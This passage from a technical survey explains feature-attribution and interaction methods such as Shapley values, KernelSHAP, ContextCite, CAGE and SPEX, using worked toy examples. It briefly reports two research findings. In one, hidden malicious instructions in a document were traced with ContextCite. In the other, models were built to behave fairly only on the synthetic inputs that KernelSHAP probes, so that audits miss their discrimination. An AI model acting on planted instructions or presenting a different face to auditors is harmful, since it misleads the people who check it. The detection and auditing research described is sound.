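where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the effect of adding i to S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore adds the features one by one in every order and averages the effect of i.

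In the toy model, "not" contributes −1 or −5 and "good" contributes +2 or −2, depending on the order, so their Shapley values are the averages, −3 and 0, which satisfy completeness.

Leave-one-out uses the same differences but puts all the weight on the largest set S. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) express a family of removal methods as weighted sums of these differences. The methods differ in their weights and in what they substitute for the removed features.

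Integrated gradients also gave −3 and 0, because it and the Shapley value both split the joint effect of −4 equally between the two words. The methods disagree on min(x₁, x₂), where the Shapley value splits the credit equally between the inputs, but integrated gradients gave all of it to the smaller one.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets these four conditions together: the scores add up to the total, features that have the same effect when added to any set get equal scores, a feature that has no effect when added to any set gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

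Under the third condition, a feature with no effect gets a score of zero, but a feature with a score of zero may still have large effects that cancel, as "good" does in the toy model. More generally, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates that exact Shapley values can give zero to a feature that is relevant to the prediction and a non-zero score to an irrelevant one. It concludes that these values should be expected to mislead decision makers.

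These scores will mislead anyone who reads them as a change claim, because "good" gets a score of zero even though deleting it moves the output from −3 to −1. The zero is defensible as a credit claim, because the word's effects in the two orders cancel.

A feature's Shapley value can have the opposite sign to its leave-one-out score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for one with neither. If the patient has both, removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so leave-one-out gives each symptom 2 − 5 = −3. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the symptoms can be added. A symptom contributes +5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so each gets +1. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit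 for the score of 2, and the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested, which suggests that Shapley values match how people share credit. But a doctor who wants to predict the model's output after the fever is gone needs the leave-one-out score.

### SHAP and KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the features, which takes 2ⁿ evaluations, or more than a billion for thirty features.

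Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP, which defines v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. With no features known, this is the average output, so the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Their estimation method, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum to altered inputs, as LIME does. They proved that the fit gives exact Shapley values if it covers every subset and counts each one with the importance

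π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has an importance of 0.1, and a subset of five only about 0.0014. LIME, in contrast, gives little importance to subsets that are nearly empty. For the empty and full sets the formula divides by zero, which amounts to infinite importance, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both.

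In the toy model, this fixes the intercept at 0 and makes the two slopes add up to −3. The one-word inputs count equally, and the best remaining fit has slopes of −3 and 0. The surrogate is now exact for the empty and full texts but wrong by 2 for each single word. Each of these three fits puts the error in different places:

| Inputs that count in the fit | Intercept | "not" | "good" | Error for: no words | "not" | "good" | both |
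|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text and single deletions | 4 | −5 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four equally | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

KernelSHAP constrains its scores to add up correctly, so a correct sum is no evidence that the surrogate predicts the network's output when some features are missing.

When there are many features, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the model than estimating each Shapley value separately from random samples, but they still used 50,000 samples to explain images of handwritten digits. For neural networks they also proposed Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components and passes them back through the layers as DeepLIFT does. Deep SHAP is fast, but it only approximates the Shapley values for the whole network.

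### What replaces a removed feature

Marginal removal replaces a feature with values from other examples in the data, without considering the remaining features. Conditional removal uses only values that fit the remaining features. For example, when replacing the job of a person whose age is 6, marginal removal might insert "surgeon", while conditional removal would not.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal. This is hard to compute, so they approximated it with marginal removal, which gives the same result if the features are independent. When features are correlated, the two methods can give different results, and researchers disagree about which to use.

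Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that ignores one of its two features. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both features are always equal, and they are 0 and 1 equally often. For an input where both are 1, the expected outputs are:

| Features kept | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
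| none | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ in the third row. If x₂ is known to be 1, then x₁ must also be 1 in the data, so conditional removal gives an output of 1. Marginal removal draws x₁ at random regardless of x₂. The Shapley values are ½ for x₁ and 0 for x₂ with marginal removal, and ¼ for each with conditional removal. Conditional removal therefore gives half the credit to x₂, which the model never uses.

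Janzing and colleagues think this is a mistake. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what would happen if someone set one of them by hand. Setting x₂ would not change x₁, so the software should not adjust x₁ to match. Their argument concerns only the numbers that go into the model, so it holds however the features influence each other in the world. They conclude that marginal removal, which Lundberg and Lee had used as an approximation, was the right method, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were misguided.

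In *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi had already noticed that conditional Shapley values can give credit to features the model doesn't use. They also found that these values are highly sensitive to sparse data. For example, if only one person in the data has a certain exact income, that person's row is the only one that matches it, so income alone seems to determine the output, even if the model mostly uses other columns.

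Sundararajan and Najmi also objected to marginal removal. Take f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of the data and x₂ is 2 in only 10%, an input of (2, 2) gives x₁ a score of 0.1 and x₂ a score of 0.9, although the formula treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi regarded this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the difference makes sense, because the unusual value moves the output further from its average. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness result for Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with the values of one fixed baseline. This avoids the problem, but the user has to choose the baseline.

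Defenders of conditional removal object that marginal removal creates implausible inputs. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output for an implausible combination of feature values has little practical relevance. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Filling in the third column at random almost always produces a row that breaks this rule, about which the model has learned little. They also report that other researchers exploited this weakness in KernelSHAP by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

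*InstaSHAP* (2025) makes the related criticism that marginal and baseline removal overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the statistics of the data. This is not much of a drawback for someone who wants to know what the model computes.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", because conditional removal also has problems. It requires estimating how the features are related for every subset of them, and the scores depend on which columns count as features. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two independent yes/no features, A and B, are both "yes", and each is "yes" half the time. When both are "yes", the output exceeds its average by ¾, and A and B each get ⅜. Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B. The predictions stay the same, but A's score rises to 5/12, while B and C get 2/12 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive attribute such as race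 and C is a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits of the same model could get different results if only one of them includes C.

Some researchers use causal knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. This requires at least a partial account of what causes what in the world. The dispute continues, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

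The conditional score of ¼ for x₂ correctly indicates that x₂ carries information about the output, but it cannot show that the model uses x₂. A non-zero marginal score can, because a feature that the model ignores always gets a marginal score of zero. However, a non-zero marginal score may come entirely from combinations of feature values that never occur in practice.

### Tracing generated text back to its sources

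When a language model answers a question about a long document, the user may want to know which sentences led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these sentences from ones that support the answer. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, nothing in the document supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it.

ContextCite works much like LIME, with whole sentences as the features. It deletes random sets of sentences and computes how probable the original answer is after each deletion. It chooses every subset with equal probability, as in the toy fit where all four inputs counted equally. The method converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a weighted sum to the results. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.

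With this penalty, a few deletions are enough to find the sentences that matter, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a handful usually matter for any one statement. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough for a document of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a weighted sum fitted well. It would fit less well if the answer needed both sentences, or if either one was enough.

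Across three datasets and two language models, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. The methods were compared on how far the probability of the statement fell when the top-scoring sentences were removed, and on how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions, which is what ContextCite's surrogate learns to predict. These results are good evidence about what happens when sentences are deleted, which is enough for some practical uses. For example, when the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

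*AttriBoT* (2024) instead speeds up leave-one-out, with some loss of accuracy. For example, it can use a smaller model to discard unpromising sources first.

ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of prompts and responses. It trains a surrogate network to distinguish prompts paired with the model's real responses from mismatched pairs. The surrogate is then used to train a second network to pick out the prompt sentences that seem to have influenced a given sentence in the response. Training takes about 20,000 queries to the closed model, and later explanations take none. A version of LIME adapted to closed models used 1,000 queries per prompt,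 so the new method uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

Rezaee and colleagues tested their method on short biographies that language models wrote from lists of facts. They had each model write again, once from only the selected facts and once from the rest, and compared how well the new texts supported the original sentence. A larger gap is better. For Llama-3.1-8B, their method's gap was 0.108, compared with 0.131 for the adapted LIME and −0.244 for random selection. When they measured the probability of the original wording instead, their method scored 0.124, LIME scored 0.421, and matching words between the facts and the sentence scored 0.725. The surrogate learns which sentences tend to go together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe its scores as observational, not causal.

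In longer answers, these scores can also understate the importance of part of the input, because a model builds on what it has already written. Given the problem "Tom has 3 boxes. Each holds 4 pens. He gives away 5 pens. How many are left?", a model might first write "Tom has 12 pens" and then "12 − 5 = 7". When ContextCite explains a single statement, it leaves the earlier part of the response in place. Deleting the sentence about boxes might then barely affect the last step, because "Tom has 12 pens" is still there.

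Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose CAGE, a method that follows influence through these intermediate steps. An existing attribution method first scores everything that came before each generated sentence. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then passes each generated sentence's share back to that sentence's own sources. Suppose the last step gets 0.6 of its score from "Tom has 12 pens" and 0.4 from the sentence about giving pens away, and "Tom has 12 pens" depends equally on the first two sentences. CAGE gives the three sentences of the problem 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A method that counted only direct influence would give the third sentence the entire score.

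If A is the table of rescaled scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …, which adds up the influence along routes of every length. Nguyen found credit going to the model's own earlier output, and this calculation reassigns that credit to the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four language models. For arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, they counted how many of the relevant sentences received close to an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this count in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. This measure assumes that the model used every relevant sentence about equally, which may be false if the model took a shortcut. In tests that removed the top-scoring sentences, CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons reported in the main results, but by smaller amounts, averaging 16% for arithmetic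 and 11% for two other tasks. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with surrogate methods such as ContextCite.

CAGE discards negative scores, so it cannot show that a sentence made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz explain that negative scores made the totals unstable as they passed from step to step. They present the graph as a simplified way to trace influence, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

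## Scores for features that act together

LIME's surrogate could not fit the toy model because the effect of adding "not" depends on whether "good" is present. An interaction score measures this dependence. As before, let v(S) be the output when only the features in S are present. For features i and j, with a set T of other features present, the interaction is

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

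The phrase "not good" has no other features, so the interaction is −3 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −4. Mathematicians call this a second difference because it subtracts one difference from another. It is the effect of adding "not" when "good" is present, minus the effect of adding "not" when "good" is absent. Swapping the two words' roles gives the same number. An interaction of zero means the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects.

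A negative interaction can mean that features are redundant rather than opposed. Suppose that either of two words alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and that both together also raise it to 1. Their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second word adds nothing once the first is present.

Interactions also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose the log-odds of a positive review, log(p/(1 − p)), start at 0 and each of two words adds 2. The words do not interact on that scale, but the probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28. An analyst who reports an interaction therefore has to state the scale, as well as what replaces the missing words.

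### Larger groups

With more than two features, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are present. In an extension of the toy model to "not only good", "only" has no effect unless both other words are present, in which case the output is +3. Without "only", the interaction between "not" and "good" is still −4. With "only", it is 3 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = +2. The change from −4 to +2 is a three-way interaction of 6.

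The Möbius decomposition extends this calculation to groups of any size. The economist John Harsanyi used the same quantities in game theory, so some researchers call them Harsanyi interactions. The effect of a group S is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |W|) · v(W),

where the sum covers every subset W of S, including the empty set and S itself. In effect, m(S) is what remains of the group's output after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. For "not only good", the effects are −1 for "not", +2 for "good", −4 for those two together and +6 for all three words. The others are zero. Adding the effects of all the groups that are present gives back the output of any subset exactly, and for the full text the sum is −1 + 2 − 4 + 6 = 3.

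This decomposition is complete, but the number of groups doubles with every added word. Most interaction scores therefore only cover groups up to a chosen size, often pairs, and need a rule for handling the effects of larger groups.

### Four ways to divide a joint effect

The Shapley interaction index averages the second difference over contexts. It treats the pair as a single unit, adds the features in a random order, and measures the pair's interaction in the presence of the features added before it. In "not only good", the word "only" comes before the pair "not" and "good" in half of the orders, so the pair gets ½(−4) + ½(+2) = −1.

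Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, list four properties that only this index satisfies together. Three carry over from the Shapley value: the scores for a sum of models are the sums of each model's scores, interchangeable features get equal treatment, and a feature whose effect never varies has no interactions. The fourth is that a pair's score equals one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. For "not good", the score is −5 − (−1) = −4.

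The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy completeness. If two words get their ordinary Shapley values of −3 and 0 and the pair gets −4, the sum is −7, because the joint effect counts twice. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to restore the correct sum. It also puts the features in a random order, but it keeps the two words separate and measures their interaction in the presence of the features that come before both. "Only" comes before both "not" and "good" a third of the time, so the pair's score is ⅔(−4) + ⅓(+2) = −2.

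The Shapley-Taylor index replaces the fourth property with completeness and a rule that the pure joint effect of a large group may not count towards the scores of groups smaller than the chosen maximum size. If the maximum is two, a single word's score is only the effect of adding it to an empty input. In "not good", these effects are −1 for "not" and +2 for "good", and the pair's score is the full joint effect of −4. A drawback is that in a 300-word review, the score for "good" depends entirely on how the network treats a text with the other 299 words missing.

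Faith-Shap (2023) extends KernelSHAP by giving the surrogate terms for groups as well as single features. It chooses the scores that best predict the outputs for all subsets under the KernelSHAP weights, while requiring the surrogate to be exact for the empty and full inputs. Among the indices defined by such a best fit, it is the only one that satisfies completeness and the three properties from the Shapley value. For "not good", a surrogate with a pair term fits all four outputs exactly, so the scores are −1, +2 and −4. For "not only good", a surrogate limited to pairs cannot fit every output. The formula that Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) list in *ProxySPEX* adds half of the three-way effect of 6 to each pair's score and subtracts a sixth of it from each single word's score to keep the sum correct. The pair "not" and "good" therefore gets −4 + 3 = −1.

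Integrated Hessians uses slopes instead of deletions. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, observed that an integrated gradients score is itself a function of the input, so the same method can explain it. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

In the toy model, the second derivative is −4 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ is −1. This score appears twice, once for "not" explained by "good" and once for "good" explained by "not". Each word also has its own term, equal to its integrated gradients score minus its interactions. For "not" this is −3 − (−1) = −2, and for "good" it is 0 − (−1) = +1. The four numbers sum to −3, as completeness requires.

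Janizek and colleagues interpret a word's own term as its main effect after subtracting its interactions with all the other words. This does not hold in the toy model. "Not" has an effect of −1 by itself, but its term is −2, which still includes a quarter of the joint effect.

These are the scores from each rule when the maximum group size is two, except for the Möbius decomposition, which has no maximum:

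| Rule | "not" | "good" | Pair | Sum | Same pair in "not only good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | −1 | +2 | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| Shapley interaction index | −3 | 0 | −4 | −7 | −1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | +2 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | +2 | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Integrated Hessians | −2 | +1 | −1 and −1 | −3 | −⅓ and −⅓ |

Every rule gives "not" and "good" a negative interaction score, but the size of the score means little unless the rule is named. None of the scores in the last column equals +2, the interaction between the two words in the actual text, where "only" is present. Someone who wants to know what happens when those words are deleted from that text should compute the second difference there.

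Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a network built from ReLU units because its output is piecewise linear. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. The network needs no retraining, but the explanation describes a slightly different network.

Two sentiment models disagreed about the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions suggest a reason for the convolutional network's mistake that single-word scores might not reveal.

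### Scoring whole groups and phrases

An interaction score measures how far a group of features departs from additivity, which can be confusing on a heatmap. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's score by 2, and together they lower it by 3. Their interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, so a heatmap of interactions would colour the pair as positive even though the two words together lower the score. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) object to this in *How does this interaction affect me?* and argue that analysts should use non-additivity to find groups, but not to score them.

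The Archipelago method first finds groups of interacting features, then scores each group. It computes the second difference for every pair of features twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them at the baseline. It squares both results before averaging them, so a pair whose interaction changes sign, like "not" and "good", still gets a high value. It merges interacting pairs that share a feature into larger groups. Each group's score is the output with only that group present, minus the output at the baseline. For example, "bad" and "awful" together get a score of −3.

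The number of runs grows with the square of the number of features, so a 200-word text needs about 40,000 runs. Archipelago also ignores interactions that appear only when some other features are present and others are missing, which Tsang and colleagues consider unlikely. The scores sum correctly only if the final groups do not interact with one another. Merging helps ensure this, but in a text with many overlapping interactions it could put most of the words into one group, whose score would add little information beyond the prediction.

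Hierarchical explanations include groups of words of several sizes. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) describe one such method, HEDGE, in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*. HEDGE splits the text in two where the parts on either side interact most weakly, then keeps splitting at the weakest point within any part until only single words remain. It measures interaction with a Shapley interaction index that considers only neighbouring phrases as context, which keeps the number of network runs manageable. Each phrase's importance score is the network's output for the predicted class minus its highest output for any other class, when the network is given only that phrase.

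In the hierarchy for the negative review "a waste of good performance", "good" loses its positive effect inside "waste of good", the most important phrase. Chen and colleagues tested the word scores at the bottom of the hierarchy by deleting the top-scoring words and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. For BERT on short film reviews, the average fall was 0.479, compared with 0.464 for leave-one-out and 0.134 for LIME. The advantage over leave-one-out is small, and the test does not measure whether the hierarchy split the text in the right places.

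### Interactions between two texts

Some tasks depend on a match between two inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect a good reading comprehension model to match words in the question to words in the passage, and these matches should appear as interactions. In Sun's fact-checking example, "USA" in the claim should likewise interact with "California" in the evidence.

Suppose the score for "supported" is 2 when a word in the claim and a matching word in the evidence are both present, and 0 when either is missing. Neither word has an effect by itself, and their interaction, calculated as a second difference, is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. Leave-one-out would give each word a score of 2, which doesn't show that they matter only together. To find such matches, an analyst can compute second differences for pairs with one word from each text. A 20-word claim and 200 words of evidence have 4,000 such pairs.

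Phrases are harder because there are so many of them. The same claim contains 210 runs of consecutive words and the evidence contains 20,100, which makes more than four million pairs. In practice, an analyst has to choose the phrases first, for example by using sentences or the phrases found by a grammatical parser.

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem with text and images in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*. In one task, a model predicts a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. They first use gradients and attention weights to select promising words and image patches, then estimate the Shapley interaction index for word-patch pairs using randomly sampled contexts. A positive score means that the word and patch together support the genre more strongly than expected from their separate effects.

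A negative score could mean that the two features are redundant or that they work against each other, so Kim and colleagues added a separate redundancy score. It is high when at least one feature gives strong support and adding the other makes little difference. Removing the top-ranked pairs harmed predictions more than removing random pairs. However, Kim and colleagues computed the scores from separate modules for joint and redundant evidence in a specially trained layer, so their results do not show that the method would work as well on an ordinary network.

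### Searching millions of groups

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words and about 75 million groups of five, so methods that list every group up to a given size soon become impractical. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier software for interactions could handle only about 20 features. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that very few groups matter and searching for those directly.

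It uses the Fourier transform, which describes a signal as a sum of simple patterns. Here the signal is the network's output for every possible mask, meaning every choice of which words to keep. There is one pattern for each group of words T, with the coefficient

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S),

where the sum covers every subset S of the n words. An output counts as positive if S contains an even number of words from T, and as negative if it contains an odd number. In "not good", the coefficient is −0.5 for the empty group, 1.5 for "not", 0 for "good" and −1 for the pair. The first is the average output. Multiplying the last by 4 gives back the interaction of −4, and simple formulas convert a full set of coefficients into the other indices.

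The Möbius decomposition would also work in principle, but Kang and colleagues found that it amplifies small irregularities in the outputs. Each Fourier coefficient is an average, so small irregularities change it only slightly.

Computing every coefficient would still take 2ⁿ runs. SPEX instead runs the network on sets of masks designed so that the outputs combine the coefficients into 256 totals. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient. To identify that coefficient's group, SPEX repeats the runs with some words switched from present to absent or from absent to present. This flips the coefficient's sign whenever the group contains an odd number of switched words, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. Smaller coefficients can corrupt some of the signs, and SPEX corrects these errors with an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications.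 It then subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other totals and searches again.

The number of runs is roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n for n words, or about 26,000 for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000. The 5 is approximately the largest group size that SPEX can reliably find.

Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by how well the surrogate predicted the network's outputs on 10,000 random masks for each text. A score of 1 means the surrogate predicted perfectly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than always guessing the average. On film reviews and two question-answering tasks, SPEX scored up to 20% higher than methods that use only single features. Kang and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it is narrower than faithfulness to what the network did. A random mask removes about half the words, so the score mainly reflects how the network treats badly damaged texts.

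In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three contained exactly the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer, which supports the explanation's plausibility. In another example, the trolley problem was changed so that the trolley is moving away from the people, and GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was overfitted to the original puzzle, which is reasonable, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

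### Trees as a stand-in for the network

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. Butler and colleagues found that large groups with strong effects usually contain smaller groups that also have strong effects. When they removed one word at a time from the strongest groups, on average more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest. A decision tree suits this pattern because it adds one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore runs the network on random masks, trains a series of trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

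Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on texts of up to 512 words. With the same number of runs, its predictions were about 15–25% more accurate than those of a weighted sum of single features. It reached a given accuracy in about a third of the total time SPEX took for a small sentiment model, and about a fifth for a model that matches images to captions. In simulations where large groups mattered but their smaller subsets did not, the trees did poorly.

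*ProxySPEX* still explains the trees, which may differ from the network. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) address this with ProxySHAP, which they present in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. An interaction index for a sum of two functions is the sum of their indices, so

interaction in the network = interaction in the trees + interaction in the error,

where the error is the network's output minus the trees' prediction. ProxySHAP computes the first term exactly, with a method that remains fast for deep trees, and estimates the second from the runs it already has.

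Correcting for the error can make the estimates worse overall, because the correction's random variation grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, they advise using the trees alone unless the number of runs is very large.

Across 54 datasets, including tables, text, images and molecules, ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP, often by orders of magnitude. Thies and colleagues checked the estimates by brute force for inputs of up to 25 features, since this is possible only for small inputs. For larger tables, they explained models made of trees, for which they could compute the right answers directly. They acknowledge that this could favour ProxySHAP, which is also based on trees, but it did better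 on other kinds of models too.

### Whether networks use few interactions

The success of these methods suggests that a short list of interactions can describe much of a network's behaviour on one input. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*. They say that a network typically encodes only 50 to 150 interactions for an input, and call these its "primitive inference patterns". They use two types of interaction. An AND interaction takes effect when all the words in a group are present, and an OR interaction when at least one is. In one of their examples, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to a language model's score for "acceleration" as the next word.

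Part of the argument for this claim is that the interactions reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a theoretical guarantee and concludes that interactions make up the model's internal logic. But the guarantee follows from algebra alone. The Möbius decomposition has as many effects as there are subsets of the input features, so it can reproduce any table of outputs, including one filled with random numbers.

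Sparsity is better evidence, because a table of random numbers would not be sparse. Qin and colleagues found that the strongest 3–5% of interactions were enough to nearly match language models' outputs on every masked version of a question. This is a real regularity in how the models respond to missing words.

A short description of a network's outputs need not match the network's own units. For example, a network can use just two ReLU units to output 1 if at least five of ten words are present and 0 otherwise. It computes ReLU(s − 4) − ReLU(s − 5), where s is the number of words present. The Möbius decomposition of the same function has 638 non-zero AND interactions. Conversely, thousands of units could together compute a single interaction. Two networks with the same outputs have the same interactions, even if they compute those outputs differently.

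Butler and colleagues are more cautious. They say ProxySPEX finds which combinations of inputs matter, but how the model computes with them is a further question for mechanistic interpretability. To study attention heads, the components that carry out attention in a transformer, they switched off the heads themselves and measured the interactions among them.

Qin and colleagues also found that the interactions can change a great deal when the output does not. They made trivial changes to the wording around multiple-choice questions, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In their case studies, 60–80% of the strong interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model gave the same answer. For one question, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

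They take this as a sign of hidden instability inside the models, but the decomposition may instead exaggerate small changes. The AND effect of a group of five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so slight shifts in each can build up. That would fit their finding that larger groups were less stable, and Kang and colleagues' reason for avoiding the Möbius decomposition. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

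In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence. Yu co-authored both SPEX and ProxySPEX. They judge that SPEX partly meets three of the levels but does not address the other two, which are whether its results are stable and mean the same thing to different users, and whether they lead to predictions that new experiments confirm.

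Interactions may still be useful for monitoring a network even if they are not its units of computation. Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions while fine-tuning language models (training them further on examples of a particular task). In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models mostly lost interactions that involved many words and largely cancelled one another out. Later training added new interactions of the same kind, and their growth closely followed the widening gap between the models' errors on training examples and on new ones. Zhang and colleagues propose using this growth as a signal to stop training.

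## Extracting a short passage as the reason

Researchers get extractive rationales by taking the highest-scoring words from an attribution, searching for a small set of words that preserves the model's prediction, or training a model that selects words and predicts from those words alone.

Taking the highest-scoring words requires only a cut-off, such as the top 10%. In the toy model, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give −3 to "not" and 0 to "good", so "not" ranks first by magnitude in "not good". Unlike a search, this procedure does not check whether the model would make the same prediction from the chosen words.

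### Searching for words that suffice

Suppose the toy model's verdict is negative when its output is below zero and positive when it is above zero. The output is −1 for "not" alone and −3 for "not good", so both verdicts are negative. "Good" alone does not give a negative verdict, so the smallest sufficient subset is "not". This rationale is correct, but someone who sees only "not" cannot tell that "good" raises the output on its own and lowers it after "not".

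The answer also depends on what counts as the same prediction. If the output must stay within 1 of −3, only the full phrase is sufficient. There may also be several smallest subsets. If either of two words would produce the prediction on its own, each is a complete rationale, and a search that stops at the first one misses the other.

Trying every subset is impractical for long texts. A faster search goes through the words once and deletes each word whose removal doesn't change the verdict, but the result can depend on the order. For example, "not only good" has an output of +3. If the search starts with "only", deleting it leaves "not good", which is negative, so "only" stays. Deleting "not" leaves "only good", with an output of +2, so the search deletes "not". Deleting "good" would leave an output of 0, so "good" stays. The search ends with "only good", although "good" alone would have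 been enough.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, recommend a procedure of this kind, called predict-select-verify. The model predicts from the full text, a second component selects some words, and the model runs again on those words alone to confirm that they lead to the same prediction. Most models have never been trained on fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg included randomly masked texts when fine-tuning theirs. Many selections can pass the check, and Jacovi and Goldberg favour those that help explain why the model chose one class over another.

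### A selector and a predictor

Lei and colleagues' model for beer reviews has two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the full review, computes the probability of selecting each word, and uses these probabilities to make a random selection. In one version it draws each word independently, and in another each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. The predictor receives only the selected words and predicts the reviewer's rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

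For a review with rating y, the cost of a selection z is

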